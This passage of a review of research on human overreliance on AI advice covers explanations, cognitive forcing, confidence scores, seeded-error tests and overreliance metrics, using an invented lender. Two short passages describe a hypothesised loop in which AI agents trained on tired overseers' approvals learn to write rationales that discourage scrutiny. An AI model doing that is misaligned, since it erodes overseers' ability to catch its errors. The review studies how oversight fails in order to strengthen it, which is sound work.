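A run of correct outputs can also lead people to trust later wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

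That error rate is far higher than in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients, so the figures do not predict what happens in a hospital. But they show that experts can follow wrong advice even without a persuasive explanation. In another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some overreliance on AI may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

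Fear of blame could push overseers towards either accepting or rejecting an output. Doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a right one. Sánchez treats the effect of these risks on doctors' behaviour as untested. At the lender, an explanation might make the officer more likely to accept the model's output because it gives her a reason to put on file, whereas she has to write her own if she overrides the model.

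### Does using AI weaken the ability to check it?

The best-known evidence that using AI might weaken people's own skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems flag possible polyps on a screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Sánchez notes that the doctors may have had different patients in the second period, and that the study does not show that any loss of skill lasts.

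A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before the period with AI and 27.2% after it. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not reliably different from the starting rate. A moderate loss is still possible, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%.

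The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would not reassure a lender whose officers use a model every day, because those officers are more like the Polish doctors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a much broader claim, "Oversight degrades the overseer". It focuses on AI agents, which can produce plans and actions faster than anyone can review them. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The plan served as an explanation, but nobody compared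 it with the agent's actions.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations will solve this, because using an explanation requires critical thinking, which they believe extended AI use weakens. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve anything with a fluent rationale, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to write rationales that discourage scrutiny.

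Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new experiment, and their evidence for a lasting decline in skill is mostly indirect. They combine older research on automation, the Polish colonoscopy study, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, and developers' reports that they struggle to stay engaged. The developer studies are relevant to approval fatigue, but they don't measure changes in ability. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that follows overseers of agents over months and counts the errors they catch. Their claim is a good reason to look for loss of skill, but it does not establish how common or lasting that loss is.

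### When should an explanation be expected to help?

Taken together, the evidence suggests six conditions that a provider or deployer can check for its own system:

1. Wrong outputs leave a sign that the overseer can see, either in the explanation or in a record it points to. The lender can take past recommendations that it knows were wrong and count how many have one.
2. Overseers recognise the sign. Officers can review some of those cases without time pressure, knowing that some contain errors.
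3. Checking with the explanation takes much less effort than deciding the case without it. The lender can time both.
4. The working day leaves room for the check, and overseers lose nothing by making it. Quotas, appraisals and the consequences of recent overrides will show whether this is so.
5. Overseers respond to what the explanation contains. In a trial on old files, the lender can give some officers an empty explanation, such as "the system considered all relevant factors". If this raises acceptance of wrong outputs as much as the real explanation does, the content is probably not helping them.
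6. Overseers can still judge cases without the system. The lender can have them decide a few unaided each month and follow the results.

The first condition, that an error leaves a visible sign, limits how many errors explanations can help officers catch. Suppose 40% of the lender's 1,000 wrong recommendations leave a sign, officers look for it in half of those cases, and they recognise it and act on it in 80% of the cases where they look. Officers would then catch 160 errors using the explanations, including some they would have caught anyway. Even if they checked every file and never missed a sign, the explanations would not help them catch the 600 errors that leave none.

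## What else reduces overreliance, and what does it cost?

Besides adding explanations, an organisation can change when overseers see an output, show them how uncertain it is, or withhold some outputs. Most of these measures take time or lead overseers to reject correct outputs more often.

### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an output. They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the simple designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The cognitive forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer on their own before seeing it, after which they could revise their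 answer.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the simple designs and 48% with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time in the simple designs and 27% with cognitive forcing. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals.

Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing, barely more than the 56% in the simple designs. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that people's accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of the gain on the meals where the AI was wrong.

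Participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a lender that lets its officers choose the interface they like best may get more overreliance. A 30-second wait on each application also adds 100 minutes a day for an officer who handles 200.

A milder form of cognitive forcing shows only part of an explanation and leaves people to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with a suggestion alone, but full explanations reduced it more. Both tasks let people check a full explanation against the problem, so hiding part of it probably made checking harder.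 People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from the explanations, as they did from cognitive forcing in the meal experiment. Such measures may therefore help least with the overseers most inclined to simply accept the AI's suggestions.

### Less overreliance without better judgement

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures in an experiment with 400 crowd workers. Each participant answered two hard questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made half of the advice on the test questions wrong.

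One group saw plain advice with a short explanation. Another was also told, in a disclaimer, to verify the advice. A third saw the words with the highest model uncertainty highlighted in red. The fourth saw an argument for the answer but not the answer, so they had to work it out. The table includes only cases from the law questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio |
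| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the first rate divided by the second, and a ratio of 1 means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some analyses, but only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly, and only on the law questions.

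A measure can reduce overreliance without improving anyone's judgement. If software cancelled one in five acceptances at random, acceptance of wrong advice would fall from 56% to 45%, but acceptance of right advice would also fall, from 66% to 53%. The ratio between the two would stay the same because people would be no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Highlighting did only a little better than this. Given 100 right and 100 wrong pieces of advice, people who saw plain advice would accept 66 of the right pieces and reject 44 of the wrong ones, making 110 appropriate decisions. With highlighting, they would make 114. If 160 pieces were right and 40 wrong, highlighting would reduce the number of appropriate decisions from about 123 to 108. At these rates, highlighting increases that number only if more than about 44% of the advice is wrong. The real trade-off could be better or worse,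 because the fall in acceptance of right advice was not statistically significant.

Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Leaving out the answer took the most time. In the jar task, it nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate. It also reduced the share who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, perhaps because the remaining arithmetic did not seem worth the effort.

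The disclaimer had almost no drawbacks, but the evidence that it reduces overreliance is weak. That evidence comes from two law questions and one of many statistical tests, and Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times, whereas a loan officer would see it 200 times a day.

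Everyone in the experiment, including the group given plain advice, had to answer alone before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The three measures might have had different effects on people who saw the advice immediately.

### Showing how sure the system is

Overseers can use a confidence score to decide which outputs to check. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the outputs with a score of 80% are correct. Suppose the invented lender's model gives 8,000 of its 10,000 recommendations a score of 95% and the other 2,000 a score of 70%, and both scores are calibrated. The 2,000 uncertain recommendations contain 600 of the model's 1,000 errors. Officers who check only those files, a fifth of the total, can find up to 60% of the errors. The other 400 errors come with a score of 95%, which encourages officers to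 accept them.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles alone and then with advice from a scripted AI. The AI was right on ten puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On eight puzzles the label was helpful because it gave high confidence to a right answer or low confidence to a wrong one. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on these puzzles after they saw the advice, but by only 2 points on the seven where the label was misleading. Misleading labels led people to accept more wrong answers that came with high confidence. When a right answer came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong one usually stayed wrong.

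Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but those labels always matched the truth, which is a much stricter standard than ordinary calibration. A calibrated model is still confidently wrong some of the time, as the lender's is in 400 cases. The 20-point gain therefore shows what people could achieve with labels that are never wrong. Nobody in the study worked without labels, so the study does not show whether ordinary confidence scores are better than none.

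Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) did include that comparison in a smaller experiment, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. They asked 50 people without training in skin cancer diagnosis to classify 15 skin images as cancer or benign, with advice from an AI that was right on 12. When people first answered correctly and the AI then gave the wrong answer, they switched to it 44% of the time if they saw no confidence score, 61% if they saw a calibrated percentage, and 57% if they saw a calibrated frequency, such as "51 out of the 72 would actually be benign". Each group had only about 20 such cases, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

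The frequencies did help people understand the AI's confidence, since only the group that saw them switched more often when the AI was more confident. But this understanding could not protect them when the AI was confident and wrong. For example, the AI called one cancer benign with 94% confidence before calibration, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer on their own.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current language models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on easy ones. A lender that displayed such a model's confidence would give its officers too little warning on difficult applications and too much on simple ones. It would first need to recalibrate the scores on its own past cases.

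### Adapting to the overseer's trust

If some people trust a system too much and others too little, the same explanation can help one person and mislead another. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried adapting the display to users' trust. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 cases each. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

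Doctors' trust was closely related to whether they accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Participants whose trust was below 5 saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and those whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why it might be wrong. Showing supporting explanations to people with low trust reduced inappropriate reliance, the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates, by up to 38%, mainly because they accepted more right answers. Giving people with high trust reasons for doubt reduced their overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing everyone supporting explanations all the time worked less well, and made the doctors less accurate.

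Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before they could confirm a decision also reduced inappropriate reliance. For people with low trust, the researchers instead delayed the AI's answer and displayed "AI is thinking", which had little effect. The message was untrue, because the simulated AI did no extra reasoning.

In another test, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, and half had the adaptive display. At moments of high trust, people with the display accepted 42.4% of wrong answers, compared with 56.4% for those without it.

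A lender would struggle to use this method because it depends on knowing how much each officer trusts the model. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from the record of a person's cases, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Asking officers to rate their trust after every application would take time, and they might not answer honestly if managers could see the ratings. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, whereas a loan officer may never find out. High trust may be justified if the model is much more accurate than the officer.

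### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Cognitive forcing delays the recommendation, but the explanation still covers only the option the system recommends. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that this gives people little help with the alternatives, and proposes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the person. The lender's screen would list the evidence for and against approval, and for and against refusal, without recommending either.

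An officer who uses such a screen cannot simply click "accept", but the evidence can still mislead her. If the software has stored a blank income field as zero, "no income" will appear as a strong reason to refuse.

Miller argues from how people make decisions, and experiments with similar designs give his case mixed support. When Bansal and colleagues had the AI explain its second most likely answer as well, people agreed with the AI less often but were not significantly more accurate. The reasons for doubt in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment did help, though mainly when the researchers showed them only when trust was high.

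The main drawback of removing recommendations is that officers lose the correct ones. The lender's officers currently get 1,050 of 10,000 decisions wrong, because they accept 600 wrong recommendations and reject 450 right ones. Without recommendations, they would have to weigh the evidence in every file, and they would do better only if they got more than 89.5% of decisions right.

Other researchers want to keep the recommendation but let people question it. *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García et al., 2026) proposes a continuing cycle in which the system explains an output, the user responds, the system updates its explanation, and unresolved problems go to whoever is responsible for the system. An officer could ask why the model didn't approve an applicant, learn that the applicant's income was recorded as zero, and mark this as an error. If twenty officers reported the same fault, the developer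 would see this in the log.

This could correct an error for all later applicants once one officer catches it. But a dialogue takes longer than reading a single explanation, and an officer with 2.4 minutes per file may never start one. A system that updates its explanations based on which ones officers approve may also learn to write more persuasive ones, a danger Mitchell and colleagues fear for AI agents. *Co-Explainers* is a position paper without a user test, and Herrera and colleagues themselves say that interactive explanations do not reduce harm on their own.

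### Training and a second reviewer

Training can teach overseers which mistakes a system tends to make and what they look like. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends such training and adds that overseers need continuing practice to maintain their expertise. The lender could build its course from past AI recommendations that turned out to be wrong.

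A short lesson is unlikely to be enough to prevent overreliance. Participants in the skin cancer experiment had to recall five warning signs before they could start. They then classified only 53% of the images correctly on their own, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer about half the time. Everyone had the same lesson, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

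Training might also help people judge their own ability. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) describes two studies on calibrating people's confidence in their own judgement before a task, because this confidence affects whether they follow an AI's advice. An officer who underestimates herself may follow a wrong recommendation when she would have decided correctly on her own.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses, but the gain is smaller when both miss the same errors, as officers tend to do. Suppose two officers each accept 60% of wrong recommendations, and either can stop one. If they err independently, 36% of the wrong recommendations get past both. Suppose instead that half of the wrong recommendations show no sign of being wrong, so both officers accept all of those, and each independently accepts 20% of the rest. Each officer still accepts 60% overall, but 52% get past both.

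The second review also doubles the work and increases underreliance. If each officer independently rejects 5% of correct recommendations, the pair rejects almost 10%, or about 880 a year instead of 450. If the second officer reviews only the first one's rejections, the pair wrongly rejects fewer recommendations but catches no additional errors.

Each reviewer may also rely on the other. Working through a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that responsibility could diffuse between two designated overseers. If this made each of the lender's officers accept 78% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, about 61% would get past both, even if they missed errors independently. The lender would then pay for two reviews but get about the same protection as from one officer working alone. The officers should therefore record their decisions separately, as the AI Act requires for remote biometric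 identification.

### Organising the work of oversight

Officers who know how to catch an error may still lack the time or authority to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes oversight as a job that an organisation must assign deliberately, with clear responsibilities, suitable staff and enough time. Overseers must be able to get the relevant information, notice signs of a problem and interpret them correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention they can carry out at that moment.

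Incentives can undermine all of these measures. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If a proper check takes three minutes, an officer can handle 160 applications in an eight-hour day instead of 200, so the lender needs a quarter more officers to process the same number. If the lender introduces the check but keeps the quota, officers must either skip checks or miss the quota. If something then goes wrong, the organisation may blame an overseer who never had a realistic chance to prevent it.

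The framework divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers, such as developers, look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the system or change how people use it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist might override a wrong diagnosis and report the error, a safety officer might find similar errors in other reports, and a committee might then stop using the system for one group of patients. This works only if the layers share what they find. If the radiologist keeps correcting the same error without reporting it, she protects only her own patients.

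Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields developed the framework and tried out its documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise exposed unclear responsibilities on paper, but it did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors. The advice about time and incentives is consistent with the evidence that people check less when checking takes more effort.

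### Stopping outputs before anyone sees them

People are poor at watching for rare problems over long periods, so some of the most useful measures act before an output reaches the overseer. For example, the lender can hold back applications with a blank income field, leave all refusals to officers, or stop using the model for types of applicant on whom it performs badly. Someone still has to design and maintain these measures, but they work as well on the two-hundredth case of the day as on the first. A forced wait also acts before the output appears, but it helps only if the person spends the time thinking.

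Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI agents interact. They suggest that such systems may need guardrails (limits on what the agents can do) before deployment.

A system can also abstain when it is unsure, handing the case to a person without a recommendation. Suppose the lender's model abstains on the 2,000 applications where its confidence is 70%. Officers can no longer accept the 600 wrong recommendations it would have made on these applications. If officers previously treated these applications like any others, they accepted 360 of the wrong recommendations and rejected 70 of the right ones, making 430 bad decisions. Abstaining reduces that number only if officers working alone get more than 78.5% of these applications right. They may not, because applications that are hard for the model may also be hard for people.

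In the skin cancer experiment, the AI made three mistakes, with 94%, 82% and 64% confidence before calibration. A rule to abstain below 70% would have prevented only the last one, on an image that 88% of participants had misjudged on their own. Most participants had judged the other two images correctly without help, but the AI's confidence was too high for the rule to apply.

Abstention also makes the remaining errors harder to find. The lender's officers would still receive 8,000 recommendations, 400 of them wrong, so they would have to check an average of twenty recommendations to find each error, up from ten.

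## How can the overreliance that remains be measured?

To measure overreliance, the lender has to give its officers outputs that it knows to be wrong and count how many they accept. This produces a figure that can be compared with a limit, which a risk register entry such as "users may over-rely on the system" does not. Asking the officers how much they trust the model is easier, but it measures their reported trust rather than their reliance.

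### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behaviour and can differ from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. An officer who distrusts a model may still follow it because she has nothing better.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed how experiments measure appropriate reliance on AI. Of 729 search results, only 22 were studies that measured it by what people did. Thirteen of these studies reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance, and there was no agreed set of measures. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

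In the fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis, people with higher trust scores followed the AI more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did. That figure covers all advice, both correct and incorrect, so it doesn't show that trust scores predict who accepts wrong outputs.

Behaviour can also change when trust does not. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Explanations made people who had started with a wrong answer more likely to switch to the AI's right one. Average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 with or without explanations, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed this effect.

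### Four rates from one table

Suppose the lender tests its officers on 1,000 old applications for which it knows the right decision. The officers first decide alone, then see the model's recommendation and decide again. The results are invented, but they match the error and reliance rates in the lender example.

| Recommendation | Officer's first decision | Cases | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
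| Right | Right | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 75 | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The two basic rates ignore the first decision:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations = (35 + 25) / 100 = 60%

underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations = 45 / 900 = 5%

Schemmer and colleagues use only the cases in which the AI could have changed a person's mind for better or worse:

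relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right = 105 / 150 = 70%

relative self-reliance = wrong advice resisted / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong = 40 / 75 = 53%

These measures show where the 60 accepted errors came from. In 35 cases an officer abandoned a right decision because of the model, and in the other 25 the officer would have been wrong without it too. A different interface might prevent some of the 35, but officers need better information or training to avoid the other 25. The applicants suffer the same harm in all 60 cases, so the lender should use the basic overreliance rate to calculate residual risk.

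Both of Schemmer's measures are necessary because they can move in opposite directions, which a single average could hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at switching to right advice and worse at resisting wrong advice. To find out whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, researchers can test whether explanations change acceptance of the two by different amounts. Mishra and colleagues ran that test on their used-car experiment and found no detectable difference.

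Studies also use "overreliance" for different fractions. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the correct initial decisions that people abandoned by the cases in which they initially disagreed with the AI. In the table, that is 35 out of 225, or 16%. The same 35 are 47% of the cases in which the officer was initially right and the model was wrong. A provider could truthfully report 16%, 47% or 60% for the same officers, so a deployer should ask for the counts.

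Asking for a first decision is a form of cognitive forcing, so it may reduce the overreliance it is supposed to measure. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this procedure. If the lender's officers normally see the recommendation at once, the lender should also show it at once when measuring the overreliance rate, and use the two-step test only to look for causes.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong outputs

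An officer can decide badly by accepting too many recommendations, too few, or the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish the losses these errors cause by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

The comparison covers the 225 cases in which the officer and the model disagreed. The officers accepted the model's recommendation in 140 of them, a "reliance level" of 62%. Suppose that 50 of the 225 files contain a warning sign, such as a payslip that contradicts the recorded income, and that the model was wrong in 40 of those 50 and in 35 of the other 175.

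An ideal officer would accept all 175 recommendations without a sign and reject all 50 with one. She would decide 140 + 40 = 180 of the disputed cases correctly. Adding the 750 cases in which officer and model were both right from the start gives 930 correct decisions.

Another hypothetical officer uses the signs equally well but accepts only 140 recommendations, the same number as the real officers. She therefore has to reject 35 that carry no sign. On average, 28 of those are right and 7 are wrong, so she decides 112 + 7 + 40 = 159 disputed cases correctly.

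| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Ideal officer | 930 |
| Ideal officer limited to 140 acceptances | 909 |
| The model alone | 900 |
| The real officers | 895 |

The reliance loss is 930 − 909 = 21 decisions, which the officers lost by accepting the wrong number of recommendations. The discrimination loss is 909 − 895 = 14 decisions, which they lost by accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that human judgement could have added to the score of the officers alone or the model alone, whichever is higher. Here that is 930 − 900 = 30, so the losses are 70% and 47%. They total more than 100% because the officers did worse with the model's recommendations (895) than the model did alone (900).

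Guo and colleagues would say that these officers *under*-rely on the model, because the ideal reliance level is 175 out of 225, or 78%. The officers reject 85 disputed recommendations when only 50 carry a warning, yet they still accept 60% of wrong outputs.

This verdict assumes that all mistakes do equal harm. Among the disputed files without a sign, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, the ideal officer would reject every recommendation in this group, and the real officers would be relying far too much. The lender therefore has to estimate both harms before deciding whether to push its officers to accept more or fewer recommendations.

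Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found that people relied on the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but lost little by it. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. This suggests that telling people to trust the AI less would have achieved little in that experiment. In another experiment they reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction first came closer to the ideal level of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling which advice to follow.

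The method's weak point is its ideal decision-maker. Real loan files all differ, but treating each as unique gives the ideal officer perfect hindsight, which makes real officers look worse than they are. Grouping similar files avoids this but may ignore details that a good officer would use. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating both versions as upper and lower bounds. The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it does not fit decisions such as how much to lend.

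### How many wrong outputs does a test need?

The 60% in the table comes from only 100 wrong recommendations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. At €2,000 per bad decision, the lender's annual residual risk could plausibly be anywhere from €1 million to €1.4 million. This estimate is more useful than "users may over-rely", but it is too imprecise to show whether an explanation has helped.

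Suppose the lender wants to know whether a new explanation lowers overreliance from 60% to 50%. It gives the explanation to one group of officers and not to another. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of wrong outputs needed in each group is:

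n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Only wrong outputs count toward this number. At an error rate of 10%, the lender needs about 3,850 cases per group, or 7,700 in all, which is about nine months of applications. At an error rate of 2%, it would need 19,250 per group. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 60% to 55%, would take about four times as many wrong outputs.

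Even these figures are too low, because the formula treats every decision as independent. An officer who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely than her colleagues to accept the next. If each officer judges 20 wrong recommendations and decisions by the same officer have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample almost doubles, to about 750 decisions per group. Adding officers helps more than giving the same officers more files.

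### Seeded errors

The lender can shorten the test by seeding errors, which means putting known wrong outputs among the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way. There are too few real bombs to estimate how many a screener would miss, so software inserts artificial images of weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real bags during normal work. If the screener reports the threat, the software records a hit and reveals that the threat was artificial; otherwise it records a miss.

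Data protection authorities now suggest similar exercises for AI. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes regular "anomaly injections" and records of how accurately and quickly operators respond. *Human review*, part of the guidance for audits from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

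If the lender seeds enough errors to raise the share of wrong recommendations from 10% to 20%, it needs 1,925 cases per group instead of 3,850. If half the recommendations are wrong, it needs only 770. But frequent mistakes may make officers more cautious, so the test could underestimate their usual overreliance. Seeding fewer errors is more realistic but takes longer to produce a result.

A test with many seeds also measures underreliance poorly. To detect a rise in underreliance from 5% to 7%, which could cancel the benefit of the explanation, the lender needs about 2,210 right recommendations per group. The 3,850 ordinary cases include enough, but the 770 cases in the half-wrong test include only 385. The lender could add a separate set of mostly right recommendations, or check for underreliance later in live use.

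Seeds must also resemble the model's real mistakes. Suppose 40% of wrong recommendations leave a visible sign, and officers accept 30% of those and 80% of the rest. Their true overreliance rate is 60%. If the lender seeds only obvious errors, such as blank income fields, it will measure 30% and underestimate the residual risk by half. Past recommendations that later proved wrong make better seeds than invented ones, although they exclude any type of error the lender has never discovered.

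No seeded error should affect a real person. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies only where this does not harm individuals or operators' performance. The lender can use closed files disguised as new applications, or have software stop any decision on a seeded file before it takes effect. Officers should know that the lender seeds errors, but not which files contain them. If managers punish officers for missing seeded errors, officers may start rejecting anything unusual, which would replace overreliance with underreliance.

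### Checklists or experiments?

The AI Act requires effective human oversight but does not prescribe a test for it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect assessors to use something between a checklist and an experiment.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but a lender could satisfy every item while its officers accept 60% of wrong outputs. Langer and colleagues also doubt that any checklist could be complete, because auditors could always add requirements about overseers' skills or working hours.

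In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and override outputs correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different types of explanation. Experiments test effectiveness directly, but they need people who know how to run and interpret them. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test after changing its staff or updating the system.

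Both approaches are hard to apply to requirements such as fairness, where people may disagree about which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any form of oversight could pass, since a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best available option. Their paper argues a position and does not test either approach on a real system.

They suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That seems too lenient for overreliance, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A basic experiment is also less expensive than it may seem. In the half-wrong test, two groups of officers would judge 1,540 files. At 2.4 minutes each, that takes about 62 hours of their time, or roughly twice that if the lender allows for the similarity between one officer's decisions. Preparing the files and analysing the results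 would add to this, but the lender's residual risk is €1.2 million a year. A small business with one overseer could not run such a comparison, but it could test that person on a few dozen seeded files, which would be enough to reveal a very high overreliance rate.

The EDPS checklist shows how to combine the approaches. It covers training and authority, as well as whether the institution has indicators such as an error detection rate, reviews them periodically and reports them to management. An institution has to measure something to tick those items, but the checklist sets no required rate.

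### Language models

All the measures so far assume that an output is right or wrong and that a person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that these assumptions often fail for language models. A conversation may have no single moment of decision, because an early answer can influence the questions a person asks next. A long answer can be partly right. People also use language models for tasks such as career advice, where nobody can say what the correct answer was.

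Suppose a language model drafts a credit report containing ten statements, two of them wrong. An officer deletes one wrong statement, keeps the other and signs the report. Recording only whether she accepted or rejected the draft would be misleading, whereas counting individual statements shows that she accepted one of the two errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring acceptance of the parts of an answer in this way. They also suggest calculating how much of the model's text survives in the final version, tracking its influence across conversation turns, and recording whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions. Some of these measures reveal more about overreliance than others. The amount of surviving text can mislead, because an officer might rewrite every sentence but keep a wrong income figure, or do nothing wrong by signing a correct draft unchanged.

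For tasks without a right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would instead call it overreliance if a person relied on the model and did not achieve their goal. This allows researchers to study advice that nobody can mark as correct, but they cannot separate poor judgement from bad luck. Outcomes may also take weeks to appear.

For high-risk uses with checkable facts, the most useful of the suggested methods is probably a controlled study in which researchers plant errors in individual statements. They can then plot how often people accept statements against how often those statements are correct. The lender would plant wrong figures in some drafts, leave others unchanged, and record which statements officers correct.

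Ibrahim and colleagues also searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI. Three language models classified the reports, and an incident counted as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of these incidents has grown as more people have used AI. The reports show that overreliance occurs outside laboratories, but they can't be used to calculate how often it occurs, because nobody reports the wrong outputs that people caught.

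Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measurement is still needed as models improve, because the remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect. Rarer errors also make overreliance harder to measure. If only one output in a hundred is wrong, the lender's comparison needs 38,500 ordinary cases per group, so it would depend almost entirely on seeded errors.

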